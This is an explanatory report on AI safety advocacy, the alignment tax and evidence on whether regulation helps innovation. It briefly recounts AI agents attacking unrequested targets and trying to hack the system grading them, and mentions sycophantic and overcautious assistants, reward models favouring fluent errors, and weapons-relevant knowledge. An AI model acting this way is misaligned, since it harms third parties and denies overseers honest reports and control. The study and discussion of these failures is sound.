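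The most popular response on the forum where they posted it was that they had stretched the word "lie". Someone who favours a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, which is honest unless she conceals her preference for $20. The same goes for an advocate who would like a pause but supports weaker rules, as long as she doesn't tell people that those rules are all she wants. In a follow-up, *on lies and liars*, one of the two co-authors complained about people who answered that omissions are not lies. One critic had pointed out that the courtroom oath includes "the whole truth" as a separate promise. The critic may be right about the word, but courts ask for the whole truth because an omission can mislead a jury as badly as a lie.

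Leahy and Gabe also complained that moderate messaging undermines more candid advocates, whether or not it counts as lying. Some AI companies had adopted responsible scaling policies, which are promises to meet certain safety conditions before building more capable models, and many safety advocates praised these policies in public. Leahy and Gabe said that politicians and others then told them they were a minority voice, since the rest of the field apparently accepted that AI companies could carry on. If they are right, the division of labour that MIRI described hurts the candid groups, because moderate pitches make plain warnings sound more eccentric.

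But the field may sound moderate partly because many of its members are moderate. Leahy and Gabe criticised Amodei for presenting a moratorium as an extreme position. In 2026, while calling for slower development, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. That makes it unlikely that he had wanted to stop all along. An advocate who openly opposes a halt does not mislead people about the field's opinion, unlike one who hides her support for it.

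A movement that promotes safety as good for innovation might, over time, forget the concern behind that pitch. People recruited because safety improves products will bring that view with them, and they may eventually set the movement's priorities. Leahy and Gabe also warned that junior people copy what leaders and funders do in public. But MIRI says that many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with it in private. If so, those people still have their original fears, and the risk lies more with the people they recruit.

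A similar argument broke out over whether advocates should appeal to the public's worries about jobs, children and data centres. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), the commentator Anton Leicht feared that a movement that took up everyone's concerns would drop existential risk, which he thinks should be central. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, replied that advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination", and that those who refuse are stuck. The article cites a poll in which existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so advocates may need allies to get it onto the agenda at all. The two men disagree about whether a movement that starts with other concerns would ever get to existential risk, and neither could point to one that had tried this with AI and succeeded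 or failed.

An official who hears that safety will help her country win the AI race also hears that winning is the right goal. She may later use that goal to reject a safety measure that slows the country down. Vance's comments in 2025 show how this can happen. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. When asked whether the United States could pause in such a case, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares, who quotes this answer, took some comfort that the vice president was thinking about the real problem. Others in the field took it to mean that Vance was committed to the race.

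Nobody has shown that safety advocates gave Vance this concern, and officials wanted to beat China before anyone offered them a safety argument for it. Plain warnings can also speed up AI development. Transformer notes that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the danger famous, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Warning ambitious people that a machine could take over the world also tells them that such a machine might be possible. The objection about speeding up development therefore applies to both ways of speaking, though only advocates who use the innovation pitch explicitly endorse the race.

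### The warnings of September 2026

For most of its history, Anthropic tried to use commercial competition to promote safety. It would build AI carefully, succeed in business and make safety "something on which AI companies compete", a strategy Amodei called a race to the top. In September 2026, he and two of his researchers said publicly that this approach was not enough. Their statements provided a rough test of what happens when industry insiders give a plain warning.

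Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his announcement, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. Researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they believed a competitor would otherwise move faster. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

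Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and made no appeal to innovation. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Amodei published his essay that weekend and said two developments had changed his mind. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds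 of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like employees, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way.
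- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them.

Several people who put innovation first rejected the warning. Daniel Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, argued in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) that Hubinger's figure had no empirical basis. No AI system has ever set out to exterminate humanity, so there is no record from which to calculate the odds. Extinction would also require a long chain of events, from dangerous goals to the failure of every human safeguard. Researchers have produced parts of this chain in controlled settings, but Castro saw little evidence that the whole sequence would occur.

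This is a fair objection to treating 10% as a measurement, but a weaker reason for calm, because without a historical record a low figure is no more scientific than a high one. Castro also argued that more capable AI may be better at recognising dangerous actions and may give researchers better tools for testing and cyber defence, so a slowdown could delay the remedies as well as the risks.

The alarming claim did not put Castro off safety work, but it also did not persuade him to support the slowdown it was meant to justify. He wanted governments and companies to test for dangerous abilities, improve containment and monitoring, and study alignment, and he argued that uncertainty about catastrophe was a reason to do this research. An advocate who presented safety as good for innovation could probably have won his support for all of this.

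Others were more hostile. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, said that Amodei "must be the most annoying CEO in the country". President Trump called the risks a hoax and said that efforts to limit AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

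Some things did change. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they supported slowing the most advanced AI development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Trump's tone softened too. He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

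Development itself did not slow down. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic had not broken a promise, since Amodei had committed it only to admitting evaluators and had made slowing down conditional on coordination. But after two months, there was little evidence that a frank warning from the head of a leading company would quickly change what the companies did.

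The episode can't show whether plain warnings work better than the innovation pitch, because nobody made the innovation case to the same people at the same time. The warnings also coincided with the events that prompted them, so an official who became more worried in September may have been reacting to faster progress or the Hugging Face incident rather than to anything Coxon or Amodei wrote. Pressure for a slowdown was already building before either man spoke. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

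The prominent supporters were also already concerned about AI. Castro pointed out that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and that Musk had been giving such warnings since 2014. Those who were unmoved may have distrusted the speaker more than the message, and might have responded differently to someone with nothing to sell. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a dangerous race. But he noted that Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public, and he asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Some critics go further and treat warnings from AI companies as a bid for rules that favour those companies.

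### Stating both reasons together

Amodei's September essay began with the diseases AI might cure and the growth it might bring before turning to the dangers. He also said that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This approach falls between the innovation pitch and the bare alarm. The advocate names the interest she shares with her listeners, states the claim they may find alarming, and explains how the two are connected.

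An advocate might tell an investor, "Testing will catch faults that would cost you customers. I would want it even if it cost you money, because I think that a later model could escape human control." The investor can then support testing for his own reason without mistaking it for hers. If testing later becomes unprofitable and she still defends it, he has no cause to feel misled. MIRI also discloses its larger aim when it asks governments to install an "off-switch", the international controls they would need to halt dangerous AI development at some future date. It presents this as a less dramatic request, but says in the same document that it wants a complete shutdown.

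The main drawback is that some listeners will hear only the alarming half. Amodei's enthusiasm for cures did not win over the Washington Free Beacon. An advocate who needs one vote on a modest bill may decide that including the alarming half is too risky, and she still faces that choice if she takes the middle course. The middle course can also have the same weakness as the innovation pitch. A reader who supports pacing because Amodei said it would not make the country lose its lead has a reason to withdraw that support if it does.

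Much depends on how the advocate connects safety with innovation. Hubinger gave a probability of extinction, which a founder can do little with except believe or reject. In his November essay, Amodei objected to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. An engineer can recognise the first two as technical problems worth solving. The third requires restraint, and Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

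## Does making AI safer also make it more capable?

Advocates who present AI safety as good for innovation often rely on the technical claim that methods that make a model safer also make it more capable. This is true of some methods, but it can't be true of those that work by removing an ability.

### The alignment tax

The idea of an alignment tax, the price a developer pays to make a system aligned, came from Yudkowsky, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term, according to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, separates three kinds of cost:

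- Performance: the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one.
- Development: the developer pays for researchers, computing and human feedback.
- Time to deployment: the developer has to wait before the raw model is aligned enough to release.

A performance tax can be expressed as extra computing. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original model's single answer, it needs twice the computing, so the tax is 100%.

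The LessWrong forum's entry on the *alignment tax* describes two extremes. With "No Tax", alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system. With "Max Tax", alignment eliminates all performance, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI. According to the entry, the truth is probably somewhere in between. A negative alignment tax, where alignment improves performance, would be better than "No Tax".

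Christiano distinguished two responses to the *alignment tax*, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term summarises. One is to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers to accept it or by helping groups of them accept it together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Amodei's proposal that companies agree on limits to their pace is a way of paying the tax. Rosenblatt's proposals are almost entirely about reducing it, and he hopes to push it below zero.

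An alignment method has a negative alignment tax only if it improves the model more than spending the same money on something else would. Suppose a company spends $1 million on an alignment method that raises its model's test score by two points, when spending that money on better training data would have raised it by five. The company gave up three points by choosing the alignment method. Even if most alignment methods had no tax, a safe version of a very powerful system could still be harder to build than a dangerous one, because the few methods that matter most for safety might have a high tax.

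### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety work with commercial value. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more suggestions for stories. A version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF wrote a story about the frog.

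That version was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained in three steps:

1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model wrote between four and nine answers to the same request, and people ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
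3. The first model answered new requests, the reward model scored its answers, and training adjusted the first model to earn higher scores. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the model produced in step 1.

The reward model turns human taste into a number. If it gives answer A a score of r(A) and answer B a score of r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

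Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

InstructGPT had obvious commercial appeal. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred a small version of it to the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. In tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The third step of InstructGPT's training used less than 2% as much computing as the original training of GPT-3.

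InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 mainly in usefulness rather than safety. During training, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the request was potentially harmful, and the trained model usually followed users' instructions. It produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text, less when asked to be respectful, and about the same amount when given neither instruction. It was also no less biased. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train it, can teach a model any behaviour that raters reward, and developers first used it to train simulated robots and to play Atari games.

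### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF initially made GPT-3 worse at standard tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing sensible endings to everyday situations (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. They called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use unaligned models.

The researchers then mixed some of the original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text, into the third step. This reduced the performance drops on every test, and raters liked the answers no less. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on both reading tests and on translation. A simpler idea, increasing the penalty for drifting, worked less well.

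Anthropic reported a more favourable result the following month in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers had already found, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), that modest alignment measures did not compromise the performance of large models. For the 2022 paper, they applied RLHF to seven models of different sizes and collected two sets of human choices. In one, people chose the more helpful answer, and in the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the worse one.

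The small models performed worse after RLHF, a decline the researchers described as severe alignment taxes. But the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better than before on most language tests when given no worked examples, and about as well as before when given some. RLHF also improved the larger models' programming, although hardly any of the feedback concerned code. Bai and colleagues concluded that "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models", which AE Studio later quoted to support its case.

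The gains were modest. On the programming test, giving the model a suitable prompt worked slightly better than training it with RLHF. The small models may also have been at a disadvantage because nearly all the feedback was on answers written by the largest model.

More importantly, Bai and colleagues compared a raw model with one trained to be both helpful and harmless, so the improvement they found doesn't show how harmlessness training alone affected capability. Other results in the paper suggest that the two goals conflict. People who judged only helpfulness preferred a model trained only to be helpful. A reward model trained on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. Some early versions of the assistant were overcautious and told users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. The conflict shrank in larger reward models, but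 the researchers still expected that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin".

The package as a whole had a negative alignment tax, but one part of it, harmlessness, probably had a positive one. A company that cared only about sales could drop much of the harmlessness part and keep the rest.

Human approval is also an imperfect guide to honesty. In one test, the reward model gave a much higher score to a fluent explanation of American presidential elections that contained errors than to an assistant's admission that it did not know how they work. Bai and colleagues warned that once a model's mistakes become too subtle for people to notice, training will no longer penalise them properly. They also worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface". RLHF can therefore make a product much better without solving alignment for behaviour that nobody sees.

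### Three of AE Studio's ten studies

Three of the ten technical papers that Rosenblatt cited show how different the evidence is.

In *Aligner*, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to rewrite the answers of larger ones, and tested it on 11 models. On average, it improved helpfulness by 68.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. This is good evidence that one method can improve both. But the researchers judged harmlessness from the models' answers, which is weak evidence of what a model would do if it thought nobody was checking. Rewriting also adds some computing to every answer.

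Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that RLHF made a model with 3 billion parameters markedly worse at standard language tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Many methods for preventing this loss also weakened the alignment training. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise. This is a useful way to reduce the tax, but it is poor evidence that alignment makes models more capable.

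*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) describes a method in which a model generates many candidate plans, combines the better ones and refines the results. With this method, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved more than 98% of the problems in two sets of planning tasks, such as arranging a trip within a budget. A company would want the method whether or not it cared about alignment, and the experiments don't test whether it makes the model less likely to cause harm.

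### When a safety score is really a capability score

If a safety test mostly measures general ability, a study that uses it will find that safety and capability rise together, because it has measured the same thing twice. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how often this happens. The title refers to presenting capability work or ordinary product work as progress on safety.

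They first gave each model a single capability score. They put its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that differs most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, which suggests that a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others.

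Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, where a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, is about 82%.

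| Test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally when making decisions | 33.2% |
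| GCG | It resists computer-generated text designed to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids unethical conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety tests rose closely with capability, so a developer could improve them simply by training a larger model. But more capable models also tended to be more sycophantic and to have more knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The researchers therefore rejected the idea that general progress makes AI safer overall.

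Small differences in how researchers measure the same quality can matter a great deal. A well-calibrated model knows how likely it is to be right, so that when it says it is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, called RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. This is because the Brier score combines two things:

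Brier score = calibration error + p(1 − p), averaged over the model's answers,

where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, and a lower total is better. Suppose one model always says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while another says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. But the first gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the second gets 0.24. Someone who compared the two scores might think that the first model was better at judging its own limits, when it only knew more answers.

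Companies sometimes use the wrong measure of safety. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting results from part of BBQ, a bias test, as a sign of safety. In that part, the text supplies the correct answer, and the test's creators had included it to check ordinary question-answering. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

These correlations are limited evidence about the alignment tax because they compare different models at one time, and do not show what happens to one model when its developer adds a safety measure. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers left out areas that had no established tests, such as finding hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a test is good.

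Ren and colleagues also claimed more than their results support when they called alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. The alignment tests they examined measure whether people like a model's answers. If scores on those tests mostly reflect capability, that is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show that getting a system to pursue its developers' goals when nobody is watching is the same as making it more capable.

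### Later measurements

Since 2025, researchers have measured how safety training affects the capabilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) took models that had already learned to reason and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but worse at reasoning. Training on short, immediate refusals made them very safe but damaged their reasoning more than training on examples in which the model first thought about the request.

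Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, achieved a much better trade-off between safety and reasoning. They selected only 1,000 training examples, each containing reasoning about a written safety policy. Safety improved by an average of 40% across four tests, while reasoning performance fell by an average of 1.1% across five. The loss that Huang and colleagues found was therefore partly due to a crude method, though a more careful one still caused a small loss.

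Other safety measures are meant to reduce a capability that people could misuse. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This also makes the model less useful to customers who want to test the security of their own networks, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

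The benefit is fairly small. The previous Kimi model scored 33%, so the new one kept more than four-fifths of the improvement it would otherwise have made. Moonshot held back some of the new model's hacking ability, but still released a model that is far better at hacking than the previous one.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model need not make it worse at other tasks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats, and found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards. This resistance is especially valuable when a company publishes a model's parameters, as Moonshot did in November 2026, because anyone can then retrain the model to stop refusing requests. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous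 information if someone gave it to them, so a model with access to a search engine would need other safeguards.

### Sorting the measures

Safety measures fall into three groups, according to what they do to capability:

- Some raise it. RLHF for helpfulness made large models better at following instructions and at several standard tests. Aligner improved helpfulness and harmlessness together. Developers have a selfish reason to adopt such methods once they know about them.
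- Some cost little. Careful refusal training took about 1% off reasoning scores in *STAR-1*, and mixing in ordinary text repaired most of InstructGPT's losses. Testing a model before release doesn't change its abilities at all, though it takes time and money.
- Some remove or withhold a capability on purpose. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material belongs here, as does any refusal to help with a biological weapon. So does holding back a model that fails its tests, which withholds everything the model can do until its developer fixes the fault.

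How a safety measure affects a model's capability can depend on the task. Filtering out information about biological threats does not affect how well a model does on a history exam, but it makes the model much worse at answering questions about pathogens.

An average across the groups would mean very little. If RLHF adds five points to one test and filtering takes five points off another, the average effect is zero, even though both developers got the change they wanted. Anyone could also change the average by including more methods of one kind. Rosenblatt's list favours methods that improve performance, and a list of ways to keep weapons knowledge out of models would give the opposite impression.

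## Do safety rules help innovation, and will customers pay for safety?

A safety measure that adds nothing to a model's abilities can still help innovation if it pushes companies to invent something they would have missed, or if customers pay more for a product they trust. For more than thirty years, economists have studied how rules affect innovation, mostly in polluting industries.

### The Porter hypothesis

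Until the 1990s, nearly all economists assumed that forcing a company to pollute less would reduce its profits. In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Pollution can be a sign of waste, so a factory that has to release less of an expensive chemical may learn to use less of it. The idea became popular in American politics, where people used it to persuade businesses to accept environmental rules.

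Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2010), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, distinguish three versions of the claim:

- Weak: well-designed rules lead companies to innovate, whether or not they profit from it.
- Strong: the innovation often more than covers the cost of complying.
- Narrow: flexible rules, such as a tax on emissions, encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.

An advocate who tells an investor that a safety law will make companies richer needs the strong version to be true. Critics of that version reply that companies already look hard for profit, so a regulator is unlikely to find savings that managers have missed. The same objection applies to the argument from alignment windfalls.

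Porter answered that companies do not always make the best choices, and economists have since suggested why. A manager may keep putting off an investment that costs money now and pays off later, until a rule forces the decision. Or each company may avoid research because competitors would copy the results, and a rule that binds the whole industry can then leave all of them better off. AI safety research could easily fit the second case, since much of it is simple to copy.

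The weak version has better support. In one early study, a 1% rise in the cost of controlling pollution went with a 0.15% rise in research spending, but with no clear change in the number of patents. Researchers who counted only environmental patents did find an increase. In a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries, stricter rules led to more environmental innovation, which improved business performance. But as Ambec and colleagues report, the rules also hurt performance directly, and by more than the innovation helped.

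Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for single firms, which Cohen and Tubb consider consistent with the strong version. *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) examined 84 highly cited studies and found that researchers usually confirmed the weak version but were much more likely to reject the strong and narrow ones. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 58 papers and found that environmental rules generally increase green innovation.

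Companies tend to invent what they need to comply with a rule. By analogy, a law requiring AI developers to test their models would probably produce better tests, but it might not improve the models themselves.

Advocates sometimes claim more than this. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes that removing AI rules speeds up innovation and writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", but subsidies for electric cars also helped both companies. Abiri also cites a review of environmental research which concluded that rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That is a good answer to an official who fears that any safety law would ruin the industry, but it gives little reason to expect the industry to profit from one.

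### What happened when the rules changed

Medical device rules are a closer comparison than rules on factory emissions, because they exist to keep dangerous products away from people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, usually need clinical evidence for approval, at an average cost of $75 million. Makers of most Class II devices must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. Most Class I makers need only register their factories. Both cost figures come from a survey of mainly young firms.

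*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares types of medical device that the FDA moved into a lower, less strictly regulated class with similar devices whose class stayed the same. After a move from Class III to Class II, patents and submissions to the FDA rose by 140–315%, with the largest increases among small, inexperienced firms. One reclassification helped produce a soft contact lens patent worth $930 million.

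The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier draft, Fiedler put the increases at 15 patents a year from a base of 8 and 2.3 new devices a year from a base of 0.5. He also described these devices' safety results as mixed and somewhat noisy.

When devices moved from Class II to Class I, serious injuries and malfunctions fell, and procedures that used the devices became 32% cheaper. Rogers attributes much of the safety improvement to lawsuits. Makers of Class II devices could defend themselves by showing that they had complied with FDA rules, and they lost that defence when those rules no longer applied. Larger firms improved most. Smaller firms had less to fear from lawsuits, because bankruptcy limits how much they have to pay for the harm they cause.

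So lighter rules helped innovation, and the threat of lawsuits kept the products safe. But liability can also seriously damage innovation. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Fearing lawsuits, other suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers of all kinds. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that patents for implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, even excluding the two kinds of implant at the centre of the lawsuits. Congress exempted material suppliers in 1998, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

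In earlier work, summarised by the Cato Institute, the same two economists found the opposite effect. US states that had capped the damages patients could win for pain and suffering had about 14% fewer patents for medical instruments. Doctors who risk large damages want safer equipment, and that demand gives companies a reason to invent it.

Actual lawsuits have mixed effects on innovation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. During a mass lawsuit, which typically lasted about seven years, the firms being sued introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected category. Their patenting did not slow, product introductions picked up again soon after the case ended, and the later devices caused fewer and less severe injuries.

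Rules can also discourage companies from growing. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that firms just below that size innovate noticeably less, apparently to avoid reaching 50 employees. They estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss is confined to minor improvements, because a firm that does grow past the threshold tries to make it worthwhile with a bigger innovation. These are mostly labour rules, so the study offers little evidence about the benefits of a safety law, but it shows how a size threshold can change behaviour.

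The most heated dispute is about mobile apps. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of existing apps and cut new releases by 47.2%. They also estimated that consumers would get 32% less value from apps in the long run.

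Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing copycat apps and apps without a privacy policy. The number of apps began to fall in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect, and there was no similar drop in Apple's store.

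Apple is an imperfect comparison, because the privacy law applied to its apps too, and its annual fee had already discouraged developers from leaving abandoned apps in the store. Still, Google's purge makes the figure of one third hard to believe. A survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues is better evidence of some harm. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

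| Study | What changed | Evidence | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Lighter rules, Class III to Class II | Reclassified devices and similar ones | Patents and submissions up 140–315% |
| Rogers | Lighter rules, Class II to Class I | Reclassified devices and existing Class I devices | Modest rise in patents, 72% more new entrants |
| Galasso and Luo, on implants | More liability for suppliers | Implant patents and other device patents, 1985–1995 | Patents down 36% |
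| Cato Institute summary | Less liability for doctors | US states with and without caps on damages | Patents down about 14% |
| Galasso and Luo, on lawsuits | Mass lawsuits | 45 device makers, 1995–2020 | New products down about 40% during the lawsuit, patents unchanged |
| Aghion and colleagues | Labour rules from 50 employees | French firms above and below the threshold | Innovation down 5.7% |
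| Janßen and colleagues | Privacy law | 4.1 million apps, 2016–2019 | New apps down 47.2%, though Google's purge confuses the result |

### How far this carries over to AI

Rogers's results, which an opponent of AI rules could reasonably cite, apply to established products with well-understood faults. He argues that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device can fail, may encourage innovation but also increase risk. The most capable AI models are at that early stage, because developers keep finding behaviour they did not expect, as AISI did when its test agents attacked strangers.

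The implant case is closer to AI, which Galasso and Luo suggest could be vulnerable to the same problem because a few large suppliers serve many small companies and the harm is hard to predict. Bengio and Privitera did not want a three-person start-up to be liable for faults in the large model it builds on. That seems fair to the start-up, but if all the liability falls on the model's developer, the developer may refuse to serve risky customers such as medical start-ups. Whether that would be a loss depends on how dangerous those uses are.

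Thresholds matter because lawmakers often exempt small companies to protect them. If a law applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, some developers might stay just below that amount, as French firms stay at 49 employees. The leading developers are far too large to be tempted to do this.

They can also afford the paperwork. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the company would bring in the $75 million cost of getting a Class III device approved in about ten hours. Delay would hurt much more, because the Class II process postpones a new device by ten months on average, and an AI model released ten months late might already be obsolete.

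Much of a rule's harm to innovation may come from uncertainty about what it requires. The Brookings Institution's *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* accepts that Europe's privacy law probably reduced innovation, but attributes most of the effect to uncertainty. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* proposes inexpensive procedural safeguards that build on existing law. Such a rule may well be compatible with innovation, and a clear one might even help by replacing several vague ones.

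### Aviation and cybersecurity

Ralston's two precedents for profitable safety, aviation and cybersecurity, have rather different histories.

In American aviation, safety rules came before mass travel. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. The young industry had asked for federal regulation because it doubted flying could become a serious business otherwise. More rules followed as traffic grew and people died. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created a single federal agency to control the airspace.

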